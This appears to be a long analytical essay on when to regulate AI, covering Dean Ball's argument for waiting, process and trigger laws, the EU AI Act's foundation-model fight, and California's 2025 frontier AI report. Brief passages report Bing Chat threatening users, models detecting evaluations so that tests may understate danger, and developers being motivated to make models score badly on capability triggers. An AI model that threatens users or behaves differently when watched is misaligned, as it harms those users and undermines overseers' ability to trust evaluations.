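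If people can find out whether a model is harmful only by using it, an early law that prevents its use also keeps them from learning that the law was unnecessary, so the mistake may last longer. A rule that requires tests before release has this drawback only to the extent that it keeps models off the market.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) put both kinds of learning into one model, where the firm may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator resets as information arrives. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it is waiting for possible bad news, and its caution also benefits everyone else. In a simplified version of the model, the speed limit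 is also the only policy, among those with the same guarantee, that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

That is a strong result, but it assumes a regulator who can enforce a hard cap and cares only about the public's welfare. A real agency would face lobbying each time it had to decide whether to move the limit. The model also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, which fits published weights better than a chatbot that a company can switch off.

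### The case for waiting

In 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball made the best-known timing argument against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, he did not deny that AI could become dangerous, and wrote that he would not necessarily be shocked if proof came soon. But he argued that there would still be time to act then. He expected the evidence to lead to a better-targeted bill and probably to prompt the federal government to act, which he thought better suited to the job than California.

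Ball argued that anyone who thinks waiting would be too late has to believe all of the following:

1. AI models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at around $500 million in damage.
2. Those models will be out of control, because their developers publish them or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

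He found the leap the most believable, because a model that becomes able to assist a cyberattack could suddenly do great damage to a valuable target. He doubted that companies with investors and a public reputation would knowingly publish a dangerous model, and he thought a hostile state would not care about being sued by California's attorney general.

In the decision model, this argument concerns D, the extra harm from delay. Suppose each of Ball's three conditions has an even chance of holding, independently of the others. Waiting is then too late one time in eight, and the average extra harm from delay falls from 50 to about 6. This raises the bar for acting early from 18% to 68% for a law that nobody can undo, and from 2% to 16% for one that can be undone without loss. The argument is therefore strong against a rigid law, but acting early could still be justified if the law is flexible.

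But the conditions are probably not independent. A sudden leap in ability would make it more likely that a developer had weak safeguards and that officials noticed late. The third condition could also hold if governments were slow rather than indifferent. Ball pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks, though he conceded that it had dealt badly with slower crises such as the federal debt. Governments also varied in how quickly they responded to social media, with Australia acting in days and Britain taking years.

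A fast response to an emergency can also be harsh. Ball wrote that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively," and that it could use emergency powers to seize the AI companies' computers and intellectual property. He did not count this against waiting, but a legislator who wants careful, well-aimed rules might not get them by waiting for an emergency.

The British government waited. In March 2023 it published plans for existing regulators to apply common principles to AI, without a new statute. That October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues still described the British approach as non-statutory and thought draft legislation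 might appear within a few months. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Sunak's decision meets the OECD's condition for a worthwhile delay better than simple inaction would, since Britain paid for people to learn while it waited. Britain has no frontier AI statute to repeal, and it can study other governments' laws, though this advantage depends on others going first. The institute's knowledge is also limited, because developers have no general duty to register frontier models or report incidents, so British officials depend heavily on what companies agree to share.

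### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues disagree in part with the advocates of waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help produce the missing knowledge.

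Casper and colleagues doubt that good evidence will accumulate on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents could help the other side in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues conclude that without a legal duty to document risks, companies will tend to keep quiet about them. They also note that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers discount warnings before the tenth, which killed its crew. A safe record is weaker evidence when the feared event is rare and sudden. This is also relevant to Acemoglu and Lensman's quiet years.

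Their 15 goals include registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In their comparison of seven jurisdictions in early 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals and Britain met one, through its institute.

The decision model shows why such rules can be worth passing early even if they seldom prevent a disaster. Take a reporting duty that costs a tenth as much as the law in the first row of the table and has one chance in ten of working. If legislators can repeal it for free, it has the same 2% bar. The model undervalues the duty because it leaves out the benefit of better decisions later.

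Casper and colleagues are too quick, though, to treat all 15 goals as light burdens. They describe the downside of registration as some unintended paperwork, which seems right for registration alone. But another goal would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. That could turn the industry's best practice into a legal standard, which is much closer to telling developers what they may do. They respond to fears of creeping regulation by saying that any later rules would come from people persuaded by the new information. That is fair, but a company can reasonably count the prospect of such rules as a downside.

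The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, ask for strong evidence before "highly committal policy." Under the decision model, a policy that nobody can undo also needs strong evidence. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its advice about committal policies wrong.

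### Laws that switch on later

A legislature can also vote now and let the duties begin later, only if certain conditions are met. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes three ways to do this. A trigger starts a duty at a set point, such as when a model reaches a certain test score. A sliding scale tightens a rule step by step as models become more powerful. A decision tree sets out different laws for different futures, such as higher unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs and better sick leave if it creates them.

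Some AI companies' safety frameworks already include promises that work like triggers, known as if-then commitments. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, thinks these are insufficient because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide how much safety is enough. A statute would solve those problems and let developers know in advance what to expect.

In the decision model, a perfect trigger postpones most of c until the harm looks real and removes r almost entirely, because a law that never takes effect costs almost nothing. It also lets legislators settle the matter before public attention fades.

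Real triggers will be imperfect. A trigger based on damage, such as rising unemployment, is easy to observe but comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. A trigger based on a model's abilities could come in time, but someone has to measure those abilities, and a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a motive to make its model score badly. Tests also go out of date, so a score that looked alarming when legislators chose it may later mean little. Process rules would help because officials would have developers' risk assessments and incident reports to consider as well as test scores.

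Drafting triggers also requires legislators to name the danger in advance, and Collingridge distrusted that kind of foresight. Skladany answers that legislators could always change the rules as technology or society changed, but that assumes a flexibility that they would still have to build into an early law. Companies would also have years to seek the repeal of a duty before its trigger was reached, and the people the duty was meant to protect might not know that they would need it.

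## What part did timing play in the making of the EU AI Act?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to finish the law while the technology changed.

In the EU, the Commission drafts laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend them. Parliament and the Council had equal say over the AI Act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). They settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The rapporteurs, the members who steered the Act through Parliament, were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the center-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton spoke for the Commission.

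### A law about purposes

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behavior, and to set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. A developer could work out its duties from its product's purpose.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added a section on models after ChatGPT's release. A general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose, since it can write a poem, summarize a medical file or rank job applicants. To add the section, legislators distinguished a model, at its core a set of weights, from a system, a particular product that uses the model.

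National governments were already discussing general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT was launched. That December, days after the launch, they agreed on a text that left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI. But Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Benifei called ChatGPT "a wake-up call" in the S&D Group's press release *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, in which the group also claimed credit for extending the Act to such systems.

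Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and trilogues began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric identification*. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the position a significant departure from both earlier versions. The position included duties for developers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT.

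| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No rules of their own |
| December 2022 | Council position | The Commission decides later how high-risk requirements apply |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Binding duties on developers |
| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Binding duties on all developers, with more for the most powerful models |

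### "Is this the right time?"

On the eve of that vote, Tudorache told Parliament that he had faced one question throughout his four years of work on AI: "Is this the right time for Europe to regulate AI?" The European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), gives his reasons for answering yes: AI would affect society profoundly, companies could not be left to regulate themselves, the technology giants had begun to fear their own products, and legislators had prepared seriously. He did not claim that AI would be harder to control later, and his reasons would apply equally well to regulating an old technology.

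Vestager gave the same answer, "Yes, this is the time." She recalled people asking her why the Commission did not just let AI go, and thought that by now everyone could see that the moment was important. This was mostly an observation about public opinion, and it fits a policy window, in Kingdon's sense, better than a technology about to become hard to change. Breton claimed credit for foresight because the EU had been working on the Act since 2021, before the alarms of 2023. He also rejected calls to pause AI development.

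Other members asked for speed. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, said that AI was already here, so Europe needed the rules as soon as possible. Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal, said that transparency requirements for generative AI were urgent. Neither explained what legislators could no longer do if they waited.

A few speakers in the European Parliament's June 2023 debate used images that come near Collingridge's power problem, though nobody named him or said that governments had regulated social media too late. Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative who usually voted against EU laws, compared AI to a flood that Europe could not turn back but could still build a dike against. Sabrina Pignedoli, an Italian independent, compared it to a river that would sooner or later overflow any dam, and wanted legislators to direct its course instead. Carlo Fidanza of the Brothers of Italy conceded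 that the EU had perhaps gone too far too soon, but thought it important to establish that technology must serve people. He also spoke of keeping a window open for governing future advances, but his worry was that Europe would end up chasing global rivals who had moved faster.

One speaker, Anders Vistisen of the Danish People's Party, drew a lesson from platform regulation opposite to Blumenthal's. He complained that Europe had been too hard on the technology giants and that they had responded by censoring users, and he wanted the AI rules to protect free expression better.

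Nine months later, in the final debate before the vote on March 12, 2024, Pablo Arias Echeverría, a Spanish conservative, made the familiar comparison with earlier digital laws. He said that the Digital Services Act and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act, had been necessary but late, and that the AI Act showed Europe had learned from its mistakes (European Parliament, 2024).

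In the same debate, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, came closest to making the full argument for regulating before the chance passes. He said innovation was an opportunity only for people able to steer it, "and you have to do it before it makes you obsolete." He called the Act a "timely attempt to control the future developments before they control us." But he did not say how control would be lost, whether through entrenched products, powerful companies or irreversible harm.

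Scholars used Collingridge's theory more readily than politicians did. In 2023, Jelinek's *The EU AI Act proposal* treated the law as an example of the dilemma of regulating a new technology. In 2025, after the Act had passed, Eguiluz and colleagues named Collingridge in defending the EU's rules.

The Act's timetable did not match the talk of urgency. Breton told members in June 2023 that the Act would take effect only in 2026, and invited companies to join a voluntary AI Pact in the meantime. Benifei planned to press for some parts to apply earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation*. A distant deadline could still help keep companies from settling into bad habits, because developers would know what rules were coming, but it would do much less to prevent harm that might occur in 2024.

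### The other reasons for the Act

The impact assessment that the Commission published with its 2021 proposal listed six problems:

- AI could endanger people's safety.
- It could violate their fundamental rights.
- Authorities lacked the powers to enforce the law where AI was involved.
- Companies did not know how existing rules applied to AI.
- Public mistrust could slow its adoption.
- Differing national rules could divide the single market.

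The Commission did not list the risk that AI would become harder to control, but the last problem it listed was also a reason to legislate early. It is easier to persuade 27 governments to accept one rule before each has written its own. In the June debate, Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat, praised the Act for preventing a race among the member states.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and for the Act it relied chiefly on its power to harmonize the rules of the single market. Legislators therefore had to justify the Act on market grounds in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law's purposes, whatever they privately thought. The speeches are therefore better evidence of what moved them.

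Members of the European Parliament talked much more about rights than about timing. Their sharpest disagreement in June 2023 was over whether police could use facial recognition in public places. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* describes a split between the center-right European People's Party, which wanted exceptions for finding missing children and preventing terrorism, and the groups to its left. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a later scholarly chapter, likewise traces the Act to the belief that the market alone could not protect Europe's fundamental values, though it doubts that the law will protect them effectively.

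The Act's leading supporters also wanted Europe to set the world's rules. Tudorache said that the Act would "set the tone worldwide", in a press release that the Bulgarian Industrial Association republished as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. After the final vote, Breton announced that "Europe is NOW a global standard-setter in AI," as Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported. Vestager and others hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt EU rules because the European market is too large to ignore.

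This aim does depend on timing, but the advantage comes from moving before other governments, so Europe could gain it even if AI were no harder to control in 2035 than in 2023. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left group, thought the aim had done harm. In the European Parliament's March 2024 debate, she accused the Commission's president of a furious desire to be first, and said it was better to be second than to tell the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

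Timing probably did little to win approval for the Act as a whole. The Commission had justified it on other grounds before the excitement of 2023, and Parliament passed the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Agence Europe, 2024). That majority was too large to have depended on a few speeches about acting in time. Timing probably mattered more for the rules on general-purpose models.

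### The fight over foundation models

In November 2023, near the end of the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, so rules on the models themselves would contradict the Act's approach. They also objected to writing untested rules into law. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of what their models could and could not do. Governments would consider penalties later, if developers kept breaking the codes.

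France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris earlier that year, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg hoped to compete with American developers that had far more money and larger legal departments. They complained that Europe would burden them before they had a chance to grow.

Members of the European Parliament had voiced similar fears in their June 2023 debate. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, called many of the proposals fear-driven and asked how Europe would catch up with the leaders in AI. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak conservative, claimed that Britain's approach would cost a tenth as much and be more flexible. After the Act passed, GIS Reports' *The AI Act* still called regulating such a young technology "arguably premature."

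The objectors also thought time was short, because they feared that Europe would soon be unable to build competitive AI companies at all. Philippe Olivier of France's National Rally said in the June debate that every passing day made Europe's lag harder to make up. If he was right, a rule that delayed a European developer by two years could do lasting damage even if legislators later repealed it. The decision model includes that damage in r, the irreversible harm from a needless law.

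Supporters of binding rules answered that voluntary promises would not protect the public. Tudorache had also pointed out in June that millions of smaller companies and start-ups might build on these models and needed them to be safe. If a small firm in Lyon builds a hiring tool on an American company's model, and the law regulates only uses, the firm must answer for faults it can neither inspect nor repair. This argument is stronger than any appeal to urgency because it does not depend on the technology being young. It also answers part of the competitiveness objection, since far more European firms use large models than develop them, though it offers little to developers such as Mistral.

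The last trilogue began on December 6, 2023 (Kalpakos, 2023, *Defining the Future*), and lasted 37 hours by Agence Europe's count. The negotiators kept binding rules but made most of them fairly light. Every developer of a general-purpose model must give technical information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training material, with some exemptions for openly released models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The Commission can change that threshold by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure.

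The deal partly disappointed supporters of both stricter and looser rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, said in the March 2024 debate that she had wanted mandatory testing for all large language models. President Emmanuel Macron complained days after the deal that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

The European Parliament election due in June 2024 pushed negotiators toward a compromise. If they had dropped the model rules in December 2023, supporters would have needed a fresh proposal from the Commission, and the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication. Members who wanted rules on models therefore had good reason to accept weaker ones at once. ChatGPT had put the subject on the agenda, and legislators could add the new rules to a bill that was already close to adoption. Timing influenced the outcome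 through the legislative calendar, without anyone having to show that AI was about to become uncontrollable.

### A law chasing its subject

In mid-2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the drafters had kept aiming at "the technical paradigm of the day, only to find it had moved on". *A Moving Target*, his account of the Act's history, describes two such misses. Legislators first wrote rules for deployed systems, and the field moved to powerful general-purpose models. They then added a threshold for training compute and duties that apply before release, but developers began to get better results by spending more computation when a model answers a question ("inference scaling"), which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers also began releasing models in stages, which makes a duty tied to one release date confusing. The EU then had to adjust through a Code of Practice,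 a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply.

Legislators had been confident that the Act would keep up with AI. Vestager told Parliament in June 2023 that focusing on the use of technology was the "future-proof" approach, a day before members voted to add rules for models. In the final debate, Tudorache asked whether the law could cope with the speed of AI and answered "absolutely, yes." Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member who worked on the Act for the industry committee, had been more modest, asking for principles that would last "at least the next couple of years".

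Leicht's criticism applies mainly to the chapter on models. A ban on scoring citizens does not depend on how the scoring software works, and an unfair hiring tool harms applicants whether its developer used the computation for training or for generating answers. Leicht accepts that reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing make sense under any paradigm, but he thinks they fall well short of what advanced AI may require.

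He doesn't recommend simply waiting, either, because models' abilities could leap ahead before legislators reacted. He also has little hope for laws that take effect later, since he thinks developers might manipulate the tests and voters give lawmakers little credit for a statute that does nothing for years. He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI rules, though he opposed the American proposal to ban state AI laws. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports a similar view of the Act and notes that the EU had begun a "partial retreat" from it before all of it applied.

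The hurried addition of models also left a gap in the Act. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents", but, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, legislators had defined that term for AI systems and did not adapt it. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so if a model broke into a company's computers, the developer might not have to report it. The Commission has since interpreted the duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind the courts.

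## What did California's 2025 expert report say about acting early?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The same month, he asked three people to help the state find guardrails for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

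The 23 contributors wrote as individual scholars, not for their institutions. The two lead writers were Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, whose article on evidence Casper and colleagues had criticized.

The group offered eight principles and wrote that its report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation." In *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the law firm Farella Braun + Martel called the report an important first step after the veto. Lawmakers later cited it in support of their own bills, but the working group endorsed none of them.

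### Evidence from before the harm

The group starts from the evidence dilemma and quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI's abilities leap ahead. It also uses that report's categories of risk. Scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions already do well-documented harm. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is growing but unclear. Some experts who have examined it think such dangers are decades away, while others think harm to whole societies could come within months.

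For the unclear risks, the working group wants lawmakers to consider evidence from history, computer simulations and adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, the group says, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

Physicists could calculate a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, but nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model will do. The group calls the science of evaluating models immature, and it relies mostly on test results and the companies' own reports. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the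 model needed them. These are reasons to worry, but a model that answers a virologist's questions may still be of limited help to an amateur in a laboratory. The group also reports that models can often detect when they are being tested, so the tests may understate the danger.

The second part of the report's answer is to pass rules that produce evidence, and it cites both Bommasani's work and the critique by Casper and colleagues in support. The rules would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, set up a system for reporting harm after release, and require developers to publish more about their models. A 2024 index that Bommasani helped create shows the need for such rules. Major developers scored on average 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world.

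The group argues separately, mainly from the history of the internet, that lawmakers might lose their chance to act. The points above don't depend on that claim.

### The internet as a warning

The third of the report's eight principles is that early design choices are critical because they shape what technology and policy can become. These choices create path dependence, meaning they limit later options or make them harder to pursue. The working group suggests that governments assess risks and plan for them while the design can still be changed.

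The report's account of the internet begins with the Defense Department building the early network for a small community of people who trusted one another. It treats a 1976 article in ACM Computing Surveys, a computer science journal, as a sign that academics were already asking for better security. The article reported 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He only wanted to count the computers on the internet, but he could not stop the program, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them.

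Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to the working group, the government had dealt with one incident without fixing the underlying weaknesses. Companies then took over what had been a government network, and more parties gained a say in it. By then, the group writes, the flaws had "effectively become locked in," and it was too late to secure the foundations.

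From this it concludes, in a heading, that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." The paragraph beneath makes the weaker claim that the chance to govern AI well may not last.

The group uses "policy window" for both what Collingridge described and what Kingdon described, though it cites neither. Sometimes the phrase means a stage at which engineers can still change a design easily, as in the internet example. Elsewhere it means a moment when politicians are ready to act, as when the group says that California has a window now. The internet's designers worked for the government or with its funding, so officials could shape the network directly. But private companies design frontier models, so a state that wants a different design has to persuade or compel them.

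### Could a legislature have secured the internet?

The 1976 article is weak support for the story. That August, the National Bureau of Standards published a version under the same title by the same author, Theodore Linden. In it, Linden explains that the 339 cases came from conversations with Robert Courtney, who could not make the details public. Most were simple fraud by an employee with access to financial records. A clerk might, for example, feed false data to an accounts payable system and send checks to a dummy company. Linden wrote that these frauds had not exploited weaknesses in the operating systems, although he warned that such weaknesses existed.

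A legislator who read the paper in 1976 would have learned that companies needed better bookkeeping controls and that experts disagreed about how to build a secure computer. Linden warned that his proposals were "quite controversial" and that many of his colleagues would dispute them.

The Morris worm is better evidence, and Congress did look into it. Its audit office, GAO, studied the worm for a House subcommittee. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 of more than 60,000 computers, which matches the top of the working group's range. The worm got in through two flaws in widely used software and through careless password practices. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It disrupted service but damaged no files, according to *The internet worm*, a technical analysis of its code. The auditors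 warned that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

They blamed the episode mostly on poor management. Nobody was responsible for security across the internet, and some sites neglected it. Software vendors were sometimes slow to fix known flaws, and sites did not always install the fixes. After the worm, intruders got into several more systems through a known flaw. In one case the vendor had not supplied a fix, and in another the site had not installed it.

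On July 20, 1989, the subcommittee held a hearing on these findings. The *Los Angeles Times* covered it in *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. In its testimony, summarized in *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), GAO again named the lack of a central authority as a cause. The hearing is probably the closest internet security has come to an open policy window, and the working group doesn't mention it.

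Five federal agencies ran research networks on the internet, and in 1987 a White House office estimated federal funding at about $50 million. Officials could have attached security conditions to that money without fighting an industry, and in that respect they had the early opportunity that the group's argument requires. They also had little time, because the number of host computers listed in one database grew from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989.

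It is much less clear what Congress should have ordered. GAO asked the president's science adviser to coordinate an interagency group that would set security policy and help the people already working on the problem, but it did not propose a safer architecture. A Defense Department official told the auditors that decentralized management had given the internet the flexibility it needed to grow, so a strict central rule might have limited that growth. And in 1989 nobody could have designed security for online banking or smartphones, which did not yet exist in any form legislators would recognize.

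Congress could have passed a modest rule requiring every federally funded site to install security repairs promptly. That would have addressed the break-ins GAO described, but it would have done little about the crimes of later decades, when most machines belonged to people without federal grants.

"Locked in" is also too strong, because engineers have since added encryption to most web traffic without replacing the underlying protocols. This was slow and expensive, as Collingridge would have expected, but improving the internet's security remained possible.

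### The price of the missed chance

The working group writes that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually," and in the next sentence that consumers lose an estimated 0.9–4.1% of GDP. The two figures cannot both be right, since even 0.9% of American GDP is well over $100 billion.

The percentages come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Cybercrime Losses*, NIST economist Douglas Thomas (2020) estimated that losses in 2016 were between $167.9 billion and $770 billion. The group probably meant "billions" where it wrote "millions", an error that makes the losses look far too small. It also names the wrong victims, because Thomas counted the losses of businesses and left out crimes against individuals.

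The range is wide because the data were poor. Thomas used a 2005 government survey of 36,000 businesses, of which 8,079 answered. He assumed for the low figure that businesses that did not answer had lost nothing, and for the high figure that those that answered were typical of the whole country. In his simulations, 90% of the results fell below 2.5% of GDP, so the top of the range is possible but unlikely. NIST's summary notes that critics doubt anyone can estimate such losses reliably. Thomas thought his figures were probably low, because the digital economy had more than doubled since the survey.

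Even a perfect figure would not measure the cost of not acting early, which is what the working group wants to know. Thomas included embezzlement and fraud whenever the criminal used a computer, and no rule about network design would have stopped a dishonest accountant. Measuring that cost would require an estimate of how much crime a safer internet would have prevented, and neither Thomas nor the group attempts one.

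### Tobacco and oil

The second and third case studies concern industries that misled the public. By the 1950s several published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive said. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous." The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, agreeing to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

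Oil companies acted similarly on climate change. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, predicted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could rise 25% by 2000 and described melting ice caps and rising seas. Later, ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company continued to publicly call such projections speculative.

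The working group mainly draws lessons about disclosure from these cases. It wants companies to publish what they know and independent experts to check it. The main problem in the tobacco case was hidden evidence, which is different from losing the chance to regulate. Cigarettes did not become harder to regulate over time. Governments got far more from the companies in 1998 than in 1966, after lawsuits had exposed internal documents. The delay was terrible for the people who smoked in the meantime, as it may have been for teenagers on Instagram, but governments were still able to regulate.

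Tobacco also gives legislators a reason to be careful about acting early. The group notes that weak federal regulation preempted stronger efforts by the states. The federal law came soon after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, and the industry had helped to shape it. The group presents this as a failure of transparency, but it is just as much a case of path dependence in policy, and the group's third principle covers policy as well as technology.

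Climate change fits the early-window argument better than the internet does, because waiting made the problem harder to fix. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and countries take decades to replace power stations and vehicles. In 1980, a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, told an industry task force that avoiding catastrophe would require a transition lasting decades.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay, however. The early studies of smoking appeared in medical journals, and academic climate projections agreed with the companies' private ones. Governments could have acted on the published science, though the industries' campaigns made that harder. The working group accepts that transparency alone is not enough, so it also asks for independent checks.

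The report uses climate change as an example to argue that early action can be cheap. The Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government, put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of global GDP a year and the cost of failing to act at 5% or more. Economists could make that comparison because they had models linking emissions to damage. Nobody has such models for AI's extreme risks, so the report can't give similar estimates for AI, though it can recommend the method.

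### Laws that came late and worked

The group adds three examples of successful regulation. Pesticides need approval from American officials, who can re-evaluate them as knowledge improves, and the rules allow exemptions in emergencies. Building codes set details as small as the height of a stair, and builders can still put up houses. Seat belts save over 8,900 lives a year in the United States, according to federal estimates, without making cars less useful.

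These cases show that regulation and innovation can coexist, but they aren't evidence for acting early. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. That was 60 years after 1908, when, by Collingridge's account, manufacturers could still have changed the car easily. Belts could still be added in 1968 without rebuilding the roads. Building codes improved through "significant trial and error," in the group's words, so legislators were often correcting old rules after something had gone wrong.

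The group anticipates the objection about seat belts. It says that AI is changing many times faster than cars did, so society has only a fraction of the time it had then. AI is changing quickly, but that doesn't by itself make it harder to control. Fast change can make control easier when companies replace their models every few months, because a rule that comes too late for one model may be in time for the next.

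The choice of cases also limits the evidence. The group looked for points where regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to learn how regulators miss their chances, but it cannot show how often early action works, because it leaves out technologies whose feared harms never arrived and early rules that turned out badly. The group does not discuss Section 230, which would have been an obvious candidate.

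The report does not discuss social media. The phrase appears only in the bibliography, in the entry for a 2022 Scientific American article on access to platforms' data. The report mentions the EU's Digital Services Act once, as an example of a law that applies above a certain number of users. It therefore offers no support for the claim that regulators were too late for Facebook, although its cases on hidden evidence would have suited a comparison with Facebook well.

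### Hedges and critics

The working group acknowledges many of the limits of its argument. It says that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, that no two technologies develop in quite the same way, and that its examples of oil and tobacco don't imply that AI companies have the same motives. It also says that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release than the internet's designers had, which weakens the comparison with the internet.

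The report's most important hedge is in its passage on policy windows. There the group writes that doing nothing now could prove extremely costly if the gravest warnings about AI turn out to be correct, but that it does not know whether they will. Few opponents of regulation would deny that conditional claim, and the report does not say how likely the extreme risks are. The measures it recommends would mostly inform the public and officials, so they are poorly suited to the most extreme risks.

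More than 60 people and organizations commented on the March draft, and the group summarizes their views without naming them. Some published their own, including the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. Several objections went to the heart of the argument:

- AI companies already publish safety frameworks and invite outside testers, so comparing them with tobacco and oil companies is unfair.
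- The case studies mostly describe policy successes and leave out policy failures.
- California's officials may lack the expertise to regulate AI, in which case new rules could be useless or even harmful.

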